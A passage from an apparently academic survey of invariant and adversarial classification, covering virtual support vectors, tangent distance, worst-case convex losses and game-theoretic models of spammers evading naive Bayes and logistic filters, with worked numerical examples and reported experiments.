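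Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik, in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines* (1996), reduced the number of transformed copies of training examples. An SVM's solution depends only on its support vectors, the training examples with a margin of 1 or less, so retraining without the others gives the same classifier. Their virtual support vector method trains an SVM, transforms only its support vectors, and trains a second SVM on the result.

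In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, Burges and Schölkopf trained a support vector machine (SVM) on MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. Retraining with copies of the support vectors shifted by one pixel in each of four directions cut the test error from 1.4% to 1.0%. The retrained SVM had about twice as many support vectors, so it classified digits half as fast. They then approximated it with a much smaller set of vectors, which gave a classifier that needed 22 times less arithmetic than the original SVM and had an error of 1.1%. The best neural network at the time had an error of 0.7%.

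The method is a heuristic, because transforming an example that is not a support vector can move it across the boundary. Suppose the SVM has two support vectors, a positive example at $(1,0)$ and a negative one at $(-1,0)$, so its boundary is the vertical line through the origin. Another positive example at $(2,10)$ has margin 2 and is not a support vector. Rotating it counterclockwise by 15 degrees about the origin changes its first coordinate to $-0.66$, which puts it on the wrong side. The method never makes this copy because it transforms only the support vectors, and retraining with copies of those two rotated by 15 degrees either way does not change the boundary.

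### Tangents

As an image $x$ rotates through an angle $\alpha$, its list of pixel values traces a curve. For small $\alpha$ the curve is almost straight, so the rotated image is approximately $x+\alpha t$, where the tangent vector $t$ is the rate at which the pixels change. To compute $t$, Simard and colleagues blur the image enough to make the change smooth, rotate it slightly, subtract the unrotated version and divide by the angle.

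The paper on transformation distance uses tangents to compare two images. Ideally, the distance would be the smallest one between any transformed version of the first image and any transformed version of the second, but finding it is a hard search with many local minima. The transformed versions of each image form a curve, and the tangent distance replaces both curves with their tangents, which turns the search into a small least-squares problem. For example, if two images differ by $(3,4)$ and the tangent for both is $(0,1)$, the ordinary distance is 5 and the tangent distance is 3. The approximation also has an advantage over complete invariance to rotation, which would treat a 6 and a 9 as the same digit.

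Simard and colleagues used seven transformations on digits from US mail envelopes: two shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of stretching, and a change in line thickness. They gave each test image the label of the nearest of 9,709 training images. The error was 5.9% with the ordinary distance and 2.6% with the tangent distance. Leaving out line thickness raised the tangent distance's error to 3.3%. Their best neural network also had an error of 3.3%, and two people who labelled the test set by hand had an error of 2.5%.

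*Tangent Prop* builds the same information into training by penalizing the derivative of the output along each tangent. In a small test with one input, Simard and colleagues found this about ten times faster than training on distorted copies. For a linear classifier the penalty is $\sum_i(w\cdot t_i)^2$, which regularizes $w$ only along the tangents $t_i$.

Unlike a worst-case hinge loss, the tangent penalty can penalize examples that no transformation brings inside the margin. If $w\cdot t=0.5$ and $\alpha$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$, an example with margin 5 keeps a margin of at least 4.5 under any transformation, so its worst-case hinge loss is zero, but its tangent penalty is 0.25. Chapelle and Schölkopf defend penalizing such examples in *Incorporating Invariances in Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, arguing that the distance from the boundary indicates how probable the label is and that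 a harmless transformation should not change that probability much. They extended the penalty to kernels and tested it on 30 points labelled by a circular boundary, where rotation leaves every label unchanged. The error was 6.25% for the ordinary SVM, 3.87% with virtual examples and 1.11% with the tangent penalty.

### A whole curve as one training example

Graepel and Herbrich, in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, require the classifier to be right along the whole curve. They approximate the curve by a polynomial, for example $x(\theta)=x+\theta t+\theta^2q$, where $q$ is half the second derivative. The condition $y\,w\cdot x(\theta)\ge1$ for every $\theta$ then says that a polynomial in $\theta$ is never negative. For a quadratic, this holds exactly when the matrix

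$$\begin{pmatrix} y\,w\cdot x-1 & \tfrac12\,y\,w\cdot t\\[2pt] \tfrac12\,y\,w\cdot t & y\,w\cdot q\end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite, which for a two-by-two matrix means that its diagonal entries and its determinant are not negative. The entries are linear in $w$, so the infinitely many constraints become one convex constraint per example.

Suppose an image has margin $1.5-2\theta+\theta^2$. At $\theta=0$ the margin is 1.5, which satisfies the ordinary SVM constraint that it be at least 1. The matrix has diagonal entries 0.5 and 1 and off-diagonal entries $-1$. Its determinant is $-0.5$, so it is not positive semidefinite and the constraint fails, because the margin falls to 0.5 at $\theta=1$.

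Higher-degree polynomials give larger matrices, and the training problem is then a semidefinite program, a convex program whose constraints require matrices to be positive semidefinite. Its solution also gives the value of $\theta$ at which each critical curve touches the margin. Graepel and Herbrich call these points "truly virtual" support vectors, because nobody supplied them as training examples.

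A polynomial that approximates a rotation near zero becomes inaccurate at large angles, so in practice $\theta$ must stay within $[-\tau,\tau]$. This restriction doubles the degree of the polynomial but keeps the method exact for the approximated curve. When several transformations are combined, the method can be too strict, because it only accepts polynomials that are sums of squares, and some polynomials in several variables are never negative but are not sums of squares.

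Graepel and Herbrich tested the method on all 45 pairs of digits, with 20 training images at a time. They rotated the two classes by 10 degrees in opposite directions. The method was more accurate than an ordinary SVM and slightly more accurate than virtual support vectors. They suggested that the small advantage over virtual support vectors may come from how that method chooses which examples to transform. They expected their method to scale to 100,000 examples or more but demonstrated it only on very small sets.

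### The loss after the worst transformation

Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, replaced these separate constructions with a single loss. Let $S$ be the set of allowed transformations. For a classifier with two classes and no offset, the loss on an example is the hinge loss after the worst transformation in $S$:

$$\ell(w)=\max_{s\in S}\ \max\bigl(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot s(x)\bigr).$$

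The general version allows any number of classes, and even structured outputs such as sequences. Let $f(x,y')$ be the score of label $y'$ for input $x$, so that the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. The loss is

$$\ell(x,y,f)=\max_{s\in S,\;y'}\ \Gamma(y,y')\bigl[f(s(x),y')-f(s(x),y)\bigr]+\Delta(y,y',s).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the loss for predicting $y'$ when the answer is $y$, and $\Gamma\ge0$ weights the difference in scores. With two classes, $f(x,y)=\frac12y\,w\cdot x$, $\Gamma=1$ and a loss of 1 for any mistake, the formula reduces to the first formula.

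Because $\Delta$ can depend on $s$, the designer can assign a smaller penalty to mistakes on badly distorted inputs. Suppose an image has margin 0.9 after a 10-degree rotation and 0.3 after a 30-degree rotation. If every mistake has a penalty of 1, the 30-degree rotation is the worst case, with a loss of 0.7. If the penalty at 30 degrees drops to 0.2, that rotation gives no loss, and the 10-degree rotation becomes the worst case, with a loss of 0.1.

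The loss is convex for any $S$, including a list, a curve or a set with no formula, because it is the maximum of functions that are linear in the weights, one for each transformation and wrong label. The loss is also at least as large as the penalty $\Delta$ for the classifier's worst mistake on any transformed input. If the classifier predicts $y^*$ for a transformed input $s^*(x)$, then $y^*$ scores at least as high as the true label there, so the bracket is not negative and the loss is at least $\Delta(y,y^*,s^*)$.

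Kernels cause no difficulty for convexity, because the transformation acts on the actual input before the kernel does.

### A solver that only needs the worst case

Training minimizes the average of these losses plus the usual penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$. If $S$ is infinite, so is the number of constraints, but only a few matter at the solution. The algorithm of Teo and colleagues therefore keeps a short list of transformations for each example and repeats these steps:

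1. For the current classifier, find the transformation and wrong label with the largest loss.
2. If that loss exceeds the largest loss on the example's list by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, add the transformation and label to the list.
3. Retrain on the lists. Stop when a full pass through the data adds nothing.

In a small example, the only training image is a positive one, $(2,0)$, which a shift can turn into $(0,2)$ or, halfway, into $(1,1)$. If the penalty is small enough for the classifier to avoid any loss, training on the recorded image alone gives $w=(0.5,0)$. The worst transformation is then the full shift, which has margin 0 and a loss of 1, so it joins the list. Retraining gives $w=(0.5,0.5)$, and all three versions have margin 1, so the halfway shift never enters the list.

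Teo and colleagues also adapted a faster solver, the bundle method, that does not keep separate lists. The worst transformed examples alone determine the slope of the loss at the current $w$. Because the loss is convex, a flat surface that touches it at $w$ with that slope never rises above it. Each round adds one such surface and minimizes the penalty plus the highest of them. The gap between this lower bound and the true objective limits how far the solver can be from the best objective value. In later experiments with feature deletion, the method converged after a few hundred rounds at most.

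The bundle method made it practical to train against feature deletion on large data. FDROP trains an SVM against the deletion of the $K$ most useful features in each example. For 4,000 emails with 206,908 word features, its quadratic program would need over 800 million extra unknowns, whereas the bundle method only has to sort the feature contributions in each email.

### Which searches are exact

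Several earlier models are cases of the same loss with different sets $S$. For a linear classifier, the search for the worst transformation works as follows:

| Allowed changes to each example | Finding the worst one | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of shifts, rotations and other distortions | Compute the loss for each | Yes |
| Any error in an ellipsoid, as in Shivaswamy and colleagues' SVM | A formula gives the point | Yes |
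| A polynomial curve with one parameter, as in Graepel and Herbrich | Find the lowest point of the polynomial | Yes, for the approximated curve |
| Deletion of $K$ features (FDROP) | Sort the contributions | Yes |
| Rescaling of $K$ features | Sort the possible losses | Yes |
| Every combination of angle, shift and size of a real image | Try a grid, or improve step by step from a starting point | No |

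If the search misses the worst transformation, the solver underestimates the loss. For instance, the search may find a loss of only 0.3 on an example whose true worst loss is 0.8. The solver may then stop with a classifier that seems good enough, and its estimate of the remaining error is no longer valid. A kernel makes an exact search harder because sorting works only when each feature contributes separately to the score. The search is then usually safe only if the list of transformations is short enough to check each one.

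Training on virtual examples fits the formula less closely, because it adds up the losses on all copies, while Teo and colleagues count only the largest. If an image and its 20 copies each have a loss of 0.2, the sum is 4.2 and the maximum is 0.2. If one copy has a loss of 2 and the rest have none, both are 2. Virtual examples therefore give more weight than the maximum does to images with a small loss on every copy. The formula also does not cover deleting the same features from every email, because it takes the maximum separately for each example.

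### Results on digits and spam

For digits, Teo and colleagues used a Gaussian-type kernel and a list of 20 transformations: shifts of one and two pixels, rotations by 10 degrees either way, and small changes of size and slant. They trained on only 10 to 50 images of each digit and tested on the standard MNIST test set. Classifiers trained on the worst transformation and those trained on all the transformed copies (virtual examples) both made significantly fewer errors than an ordinary SVM. The advantage they report for the worst-case method over virtual examples is that it used about half as many support vectors.

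For spam, they allowed the adversary to multiply the counts of up to $K$ words in each email by any factor between $l$ and $u$. FDROP is the case $l=0$, $u=1$. The margin is linear in each factor, so the worst factor is always $l$ or $u$. Suppose three words in a spam email contribute 3, 0.5 and $-1$ to the margin, and $K=1$, $l=0.5$ and $u=8$. Halving the first word's count lowers the margin by 1.5, but multiplying the third word's count by 8 lowers it by 7. The adversary therefore repeats the third word, which suggests legitimate email, and the margin falls from 2.5 to $-4.5$. Under FDROP, the adversary would delete the first word, which lowers the margin only to $-0.5$.

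They trained on 4,000 emails and tested on 7,500, all from a 2006 competition collection, and chose the settings on separate emails. The last column of the table is the probability that a random spam email scores higher than a random legitimate one.

| Loss | Settings | Accuracy | Spam ranked above legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | | 74.75% | 83.63% |
| Deletion (FDROP) | $K=14$ | 81.73% | 87.79% |
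| Rescaling | $K=10$, factors 0.5 to 8 | 83.71% | 89.14% |

The test emails came from three inboxes and the training emails from a different source, so the experiment measures how well a filter works for other users. It does not include a spammer who responds to the filter. In a later experiment on the same data, the same four researchers recorded only whether each word was present and scaled every email to the same length. FDROP then reached 86.63% and the ordinary SVM 77.20%. The preprocessing improved FDROP by 4.9 points, more than twice the two points by which it had trailed rescaling.

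### Harmless and hostile changes

That experiment comes from a chapter by Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis in *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). The book is about data that change between training and use, particularly covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

The chapter treats the set of transformations as a description of how future data may differ from the training data, which makes training a zero-sum game between the learner and an adversary. The four researchers concede that spammers may not know the filter and so may be weaker than this adversary, but they prefer the worst case because it requires no assumption about how often each change occurs. If features disappear rarely, or the training set is large, they recommend choosing $K$ on held-out data, and the best value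 may be zero.

The formula is the same for a rotated digit and a disguised email, but the maximum loss has a different meaning in each case. Handwriting does not depend on the classifier, and the maximum is a cautious upper limit on the average loss, however often each slant occurs. With a spammer, the maximum is a prediction of what he will do, and it is accurate only if he knows the filter and wants to harm it as much as possible.

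The limits on $S$ also have different sources in digit recognition and spam filtering. A digit can rotate only until it resembles another digit, which a designer can check by looking at images. A spam email remains spam however much its author rewrites it, so the limit is the point at which the message no longer sells anything. Teo and colleagues let the allowed transformations depend on the label, so a designer could leave legitimate mail unchanged, but their rescaling model applies to both classes.

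Hostile changes do not fit the definition of covariate shift well either. Suppose all emails containing both "prize" and "meeting" are spam, and all those containing only "meeting" are legitimate. Once spammers delete "prize", some emails containing only "meeting" are spam, so the probability of spam given the words has changed. Rotating a 4 slightly does not change the probability of its label given the image, because no other digit looks like the rotated 4.

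Leaving a transformation out of $S$ is also more serious when there is an opponent. A digit reader trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees will probably still recognize most digits at 12 degrees. But the rescaling model only multiplies word counts, so it cannot add a word that is missing from an email. A spammer who discovers this can pad his message with new, innocent words, and the training gives no guarantee against that.

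## Games in which the adversary has its own payoff

In the worst-case models, the designer limits how far a message may change, and the adversary makes whichever change within that limit does the most damage. Dalvi and colleagues instead modeled what the adversary earns and what its changes cost. A spammer in their model stops altering a message when the changes would cost more than its delivery earns.

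### Costs and utilities

The learner pays $V_i$ to measure feature $i$. For a word count this is close to nothing, but in counter-terrorism a measurement can take many staff and expensive equipment. The learner receives $U_C(y',y)$ when it answers $y'$ and the true class is $y$. The adversary pays $W_i(x_i,x_i')$ to change feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, and receives $U_A(y',y)$. He can alter only malicious examples, and $A(x)$ is the version he sends in place of $x$. If $C$ is the classifier, the two expected utilities are

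$$\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\Bigl[U_C\bigl(C(A(x)),y\bigr)-\sum_{i\ \text{measured}}V_i\Bigr]\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\Bigl[U_A\bigl(C(A(x)),y\bigr)-W(x,A(x))\Bigr],$$

where $W(x,A(x))$ adds up the prices of all the changes. Both players know all these numbers, and the adversary also knows the filter. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely in practice but expect each side to be able to make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic.

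### The cheapest way past a naive Bayes filter

A naive Bayes filter counts how often each feature value occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the features as independent within each class. The odds that a message is spam are then the odds before reading it, multiplied by one factor per feature. The filter blocks the message if

$$\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}>\frac{U_C(-,-)-U_C(+,-)}{U_C(+,+)-U_C(-,+)},$$

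where $+$ means spam. With a utility of 1 for every right answer, $-1$ for missing a spam email and $-10$ for blocking a legitimate one, the threshold is $11/2=5.5$.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common and a spam message contains the words "prize", "cash" and "offer". The spammer can disguise any of these words, and the filter treats a disguised word as absent. Each disguise subtracts from the spammer's payoff, perhaps because odd spelling puts off customers.

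| Word | In spam | In legitimate mail | Factor if present | Factor if disguised | Price of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1/9 | 12 |
| cash | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1/4 | 5 |
| offer | 75% | 25% | 3 | 1/3 | 4 |

The odds start at $9\times4\times3=108$. Disguising "offer" alone lowers them to 12, and disguising "cash" alone lowers them to 6.75, so neither is enough. Disguising "prize" lowers them to 1.33 at a cost of 12, but disguising both "cash" and "offer" lowers them to 0.75 at a cost of only 9. If a delivered email earns the spammer 20, he disguises those two words and keeps 11. If the cheapest effective disguise cost 20 or more, he would send the message unchanged and the filter would stop it.

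Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum, so the adversary must find the lowest-cost set of changes whose total reduction closes the gap to the threshold. This is a form of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues round the reductions to whole numbers, then go through the features one at a time, recording the lowest cost of reaching each possible total. The running time grows with the gap times the number of feature values.

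### The filter that expects the disguise

The learner responds by changing only one part of naive Bayes, the frequency of each message among spam. The new frequency of a message $x'$ is the total original frequency of the spam that the adversary would turn into $x'$, plus the original frequency of $x'$ itself if the adversary would leave it unchanged.

In the example, three kinds of spam end up with "prize" as their only undisguised word: messages with all three words (54% of spam), those with "prize" and "cash" (18%), and those with "prize" and "offer" (13.5%). Another 4.5% had only "prize" from the start. Together these are 90% of the spam that the filter now receives, and only 6% of legitimate mail has "prize" alone, so the odds are 15 to 1 and the adjusted filter blocks these messages. The ordinary filter would stop none of the disguised spam.

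The adjusted filter also lets through a message that contains all three words, because a spammer who plays optimally would never send one. Dalvi and colleagues observed that this helps some legitimate emails that look like spam get through. But it makes the filter depend heavily on its prediction that spammers play optimally. If the spammers in the example did not disguise their messages, the ordinary filter would catch 85.5% of them and the adjusted one only 4.5%.

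Finding every message that the adversary might have turned into $x'$ could take an exponential search. A theorem shortens it. If $x'$ is the cheapest disguise for some message, it is also the cheapest disguise for any message that lies part of the way between them. The filter can therefore start with messages that differ from $x'$ in one feature, which gives a lower bound on the new frequency. In the example this bound is 36%, and the odds of 6 that follow are already enough to block the message. In the experiments the lower bound worked well on its own. (The printed algorithm for the adjusted filter uses the utility of missed spam where the utility of blocked legitimate mail belongs.)

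### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues used two collections. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails, and Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam emails. Each delivered spam email earned the spammer 20, and they tried three attacks:

- The spammer adds words that the email lacks, for 1 each, which allows him up to 20.
- He adds words at a price of 0.1 per character, so he can add up to 200 characters.
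- He replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, for 1 each.

They set the penalty for blocking a legitimate email at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam email. The table shows how many of the 481 spam emails in Ling-Spam were missed.

| Attack | Naive Bayes, penalty 10 | Adjusted filter, penalty 10 | Naive Bayes, penalty 1,000 | Adjusted filter, penalty 1,000 |
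|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | | 165 | |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Naive Bayes blocked one or two legitimate emails in every test. The adjusted filter blocked only one across all the tests, under the synonym attack with the lowest penalty. Against spam with added text, it did as well as naive Bayes did on unaltered spam.

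These results are a best case for the method, because the simulated spammer had exactly the costs and strategy that the filter assumed. The experiments do not test a spammer with a different budget or another way of choosing words. They also do not test the measurement costs $V_i$, which are zero for words. In one test of changing data, Dalvi and colleagues trained on Ling-Spam and tested on Email-Data. Both filters did only slightly worse than when trained on Email-Data itself.

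### Why the analysis stops after one round

A full solution of the game would be a Nash equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists if each possible change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, and that it can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But finding it requires the exact probability of every message, which neither player has.

In general, the number of strategies makes an equilibrium hard to compute. Three yes-or-no features give 8 possible messages and $2^8=256$ possible filters, and ten features give 1,024 messages and about $10^{308}$ filters. The best known algorithms for finding an equilibrium take time exponential in the number of strategies. Dalvi and colleagues also object that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they call highly unrealistic, but their own adjusted filter makes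 a similar assumption about the spammer's reply.

They chose a sequence they consider closer to practice, in which the learner trains an ordinary filter, the adversary finds his best disguise against it, and the learner adjusts. Further rounds need not converge. In the three-word example, the spammer's best reply to the adjusted filter is to stop disguising messages that contain "prize" and another of the words, since these now get through unaltered. The learner's best reply is then to return to the ordinary filter's decisions, and the cycle begins again.

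The same thing happened when they simulated repeated play with added words. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's labels and attacked that model. The filter's average utility alternated between two values and never reached an equilibrium. Spammers add the most innocent words, which makes those words common in spam, so the next model no longer counts them as innocent. The spammers then drop the words, the model counts them as innocent again, and the spammers resume adding them. The adjusted filter still did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

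### An adversary who moves first

In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) try to predict where the contest between a classifier and its adversary ends. Their example is a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails. Malware can evade it by sending fewer, but earns nothing if it sends almost none. The detector can't lower its threshold much without flagging uninfected machines. At some point, neither side may have a reason to change its strategy.

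In their game, the adversary first chooses a transformation $T$ of the malicious class. The learner sees the result and trains the best classifier of a fixed type, $h_T$. The adversary's gain is

$$W(T)=\int_{h_T(x)=\text{good}} g(T,x)\,f_b^T(x)\,dx,$$

where $f_b^T$ is the density of the transformed malicious objects and $g(T,x)$ is the profit from one that passes. The equilibrium is the $T$ with the largest $W(T)$, together with the classifier trained against it.

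The classifier changes with $T$, so the integral rarely has a closed form. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw transformed objects, retrain the classifier, and average the profit over the sample, counting zero for objects the classifier blocks. To search for the best $T$, they propose simulated annealing, which moves from one transformation to a nearby one and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Worse moves become less likely to be accepted as the search goes on, because a "temperature" parameter falls. A move that lowers the gain by 0.05 has a 61% chance of being accepted at a temperature of 0.1 and a 0.7% chance at 0.01.

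This was slow, so most of the reported results come from a grid search on one attribute or from a shortcut that optimizes each attribute separately. In one test with two attributes, the shortcut predicted an error rate of 3.4%, while the exact equilibrium had 5.6%.

In the simplest experiment, a good object has an attribute with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8, and a bad one has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6. The adversary may multiply the attribute of bad objects by any number. If he changes nothing, the classifier's error rate is 0.2%. If changes carry no penalty, he does best by multiplying by about 4. This spreads the bad objects around the good ones, so about 45% of the bad objects pass and the error rate rises to about 19%. As the penalty increases, he barely reduces the change until the penalty passes a threshold, after which the error rate falls sharply.

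An attribute that separates the classes well today may therefore be a poor choice in the long run. In the next example, good objects have mean 1 on every attribute, all standard deviations are 1, and the two classes are equally common. The penalty is the profit lost for each unit by which the adversary moves an object, out of a maximum of 1. (The initial error rates follow from the means.)

| Attribute | Mean for bad objects | Penalty | Initial error | Equilibrium error |
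|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third attribute is the best at first but the worst at equilibrium. The second is the best at equilibrium, even though the adversary's penalty is largest for changing the first.

With yes-or-no features, the adversary may not need to imitate legitimate data perfectly. Suppose 80% of mail is spam, a suspicious word appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and blocking a legitimate email is six times as bad as missing a spam email. Once the spammer cuts the word's frequency in spam to 15%, the learner does best by letting everything through.

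Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also applied the model to 5,850 loan applications from the online lender Lending Club. A naive Bayes classifier separated good loans from bad with 90% accuracy. When applicants could misreport everything for free, accuracy after retraining fell to about 61%. When it cost them \$500 to improve any of five credit attributes by one level, accuracy was 72%, and penalties between \$300 and \$600 gave similar results. They conclude that the lender need not prepare for the worst case.

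The evidence for this is thin. Many of the "bad" loans were applications that the company had removed for various reasons. The researchers made these look worse by tripling the debt ratio, cutting income to a third and lowering the credit score, so the initial 90% partly reflects their own edits. They also assumed the penalties and used the one-attribute shortcut to find the equilibrium.

Liu and Chawla's workshop paper *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning* (2009) also lets the adversary lead. It combines a Stackelberg game with a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions. Their *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (2010) replaces the players' losses with convex functions and solves for a Nash equilibrium. They report that the resulting classifier was more robust to later manipulation on synthetic and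 real data.

### Does the order make sense?

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, object that the adversary moves first in both Kantarcıoğlu's model and Liu and Chawla's 2009 model. An adversary who moves first discloses how future data will differ before the learner commits to a classifier, so the learner only has to minimize its loss on the transformed data, which is ordinary training. They say this "contradicts the intuition of an adversarial model-building problem". In their own models, the players move simultaneously or the learner moves first.

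In the filter game from the introduction, the provider's loss depends on who moves first. If the spammer commits to plain mail, the provider picks the narrow filter, and the provider loses 1 and the spammer 5. If the spammer commits to disguise, the provider picks the broad filter, and the spammer loses 6. He therefore sends plain mail, and the provider loses 1, compared with 2 when the provider moves first. But once the narrow filter is in place, the spammer would rather disguise his mail, which raises the provider's loss to 6. The solution holds only if he can't move again, so it need not be the resting point that Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues were looking for.

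In their paper, published a year earlier, they already concede that learning against a fixed transformation is an ordinary learning problem, but answer that it is difficult to predict which transformation the adversary will choose. They say they want to find out, before anyone pays to collect a set of attributes, whether it will still work after both sides have adapted, rather than to build a classifier that stays ahead of the adversary. In their game, the learner has already chosen the attributes and a first classifier, and its move is to retune that classifier after the data have visibly changed.

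This is a fair defence of the model as a forecasting tool for someone who can retrain quickly. It does not help a provider choose a filter that must work before the next retraining, when the spammer already knows the filter and the provider has not yet seen his response. The forecast is also too optimistic if retraining is slow, because $W(T)$ omits the profit the adversary makes against the old classifier in the meantime.

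## Nash prediction games

Dalvi and colleagues modeled the players as moving in turn, as did Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* had both players choose simultaneously. In spam filtering, the email provider trains its filter before the next spam campaign arrives, and the spammers write that campaign before seeing the filter. In 2012, Brückner and colleagues corrected the theory and tested it on more email.

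### Two cost functions

The learner chooses a weight vector $w$. The adversary stands for all senders of email together, honest and dishonest, and chooses an altered version $\tilde x_i$ of each of the $n$ training emails. He cannot change the labels. Each player minimizes his own cost:

$$\text{learner:}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\ell(w\cdot\tilde x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{adversary:}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n d_i\,\ell(w\cdot\tilde x_i,\,-1)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|^2$$

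Here $\ell(z,y)=\ln(1+e^{-yz})$ is the logistic loss. The learner's loss penalizes scores on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The adversary's loss penalizes every high score, whatever the label, because senders of both spam and newsletters lose when the filter blocks their mail. The weights $c_i$ and $d_i$ sum to 1 for each player, and the two players can weight the same email differently. The last term penalizes changes to the data, and a larger $\rho_A$ increases the penalty.

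With equal weights, setting the derivative of the adversary's cost to zero gives his best reply to a known filter:

$$\tilde x_i=x_i-\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\rho_A}\,w,\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $s_i=w\cdot\tilde x_i$ is the score after the change. He moves each email directly against the weights, by a distance of at most $\|w\|/\rho_A$. With $\|w\|=4$ and $\rho_A=8$, a spam email with score 3 drops to 1.40, while a legitimate one with score $-3$ drops only to $-3.09$. He is free to alter legitimate mail but has little reason to, because it already gets through. In the worst-case models the limit on changes is fixed in advance. In this game, doubling the weights doubles the greatest distance he will move an email, and it quadruples the greatest fall in the score.

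The squared distance is a convenient but unrealistic penalty for changing an email. It penalizes adding one word as much as adding a tenth of each of 100 words, although no real message can contain a tenth of a word. It also treats all words equally, so removing "the" carries the same penalty as removing the name of the spammer's product. Dalvi and colleagues let each change have its own penalty.

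In his thesis, Brückner treats each round between spammers and email providers as a separate game, even though they meet repeatedly in practice. He argues that spammers rent networks of hijacked computers and want every campaign to pay for itself, and that a provider cannot accept a poor filter today in return for a better one later. Each side may learn from earlier rounds, but neither sacrifices its current result just to see how the other responds.

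### Why several equilibria would be a problem

The learner computes both players' equilibrium choices, uses its own as the filter, and relies on the adversary to make the other choice. This fails if the game has two equilibria and the players choose according to different ones.

Suppose the training data consist of one spam email with one feature, whose value is 14, and let $\rho_L=\rho_A=0.1$. Solving the two best-reply equations gives three equilibria. The last two rows of the table show the outcomes when the players choose strategies from different equilibria.

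| | Filter's weight | Feature after the change | Provider's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First equilibrium | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 10.3 |
| Second equilibrium | 1.23 | 2.37 | 0.13 | 9.7 |
| Third equilibrium | 0.61 | 7.92 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| Provider plays the third, spammer the first | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 9.7 |
| Provider plays the first, spammer the third | 1.67 | 7.92 | 0.14 | 15.1 |

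In the first equilibrium, the spammer disguises his email heavily, so the filter needs a large weight to catch it, and the large weight makes the heavy disguise worthwhile. In the third, a small weight and a mild disguise are likewise best responses to each other. If the provider expects the third equilibrium and chooses the small weight, while the spammer expects the first and disguises his email heavily, the provider's loss is 0.50, higher than in any equilibrium. If their expectations are reversed, the spammer's loss is higher than in any equilibrium. Both would prefer the third equilibrium, but neither can check which one the other expects.

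Brückner and colleagues point out that such a mismatch can be arbitrarily costly for both players. They therefore consider equilibrium play rational only if there is exactly one equilibrium. The players must also move simultaneously, know each other's cost functions and options, and minimize their own costs. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if an adversary breaks the last condition by accepting higher costs in order to hurt the learner, the equilibrium filter may do worse than one trained for the worst case.

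### When an equilibrium exists

An equilibrium exists if both losses are convex with continuous second derivatives, both penalty terms are strongly convex (meaning they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount), and each player's set of options is convex, closed and bounded. Each player then has exactly one best reply to any choice by the other, and that reply changes continuously as the other's choice changes.

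Brückner illustrates the result with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. In a square plot of their choices, one player's best replies form a continuous curve from bottom to top and the other's form one from left to right, so the curves must cross at an equilibrium. The provider and spammer in the introduction had no equilibrium without randomizing because each had only two options and could not adjust gradually between them.

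Emails do not form a convex set, since a word is either present or absent. The game therefore allows fractions of words, which gives the adversary more options than a real one has. Brückner and colleagues expect the resulting filter to be somewhat too defensive, though less so than a worst-case filter. They bound the option sets by capping the lengths of all the vectors, and the cap can be arbitrarily high.

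### When there is only one

The two curves can cross more than once, and in the example they cross three times. Brückner and colleagues rule this out with a condition that Rosen published in 1965.

Write $a$ for a pair of choices $(w,\tilde x)$, and collect the slopes of both players' costs in one vector $g(a)$. It contains the derivative of the learner's cost with respect to $w$ and the derivative of the adversary's cost with respect to $\tilde x$. If $a$ is an equilibrium, no player can gain by moving towards another point $a'$, so $g(a)\cdot(a'-a)\ge0$. If $a'$ is an equilibrium too, then $g(a')\cdot(a-a')\ge0$. Adding the two inequalities gives

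$$(g(a)-g(a'))\cdot(a-a')\le0.$$

Rosen's condition is that this product is positive for every two different points. If it holds, there cannot be two equilibria.

To check the condition, one can look at small steps. For one email with one feature, take a step $p$ in the weight and $q$ in the feature. The condition holds if, for every such step except $p=q=0$,

$$\ell''\,(p\tilde x+qw)^2+\rho_L\,p^2+(\ell'_L+\ell'_A)\,pq+\rho_A\,q^2>0,$$

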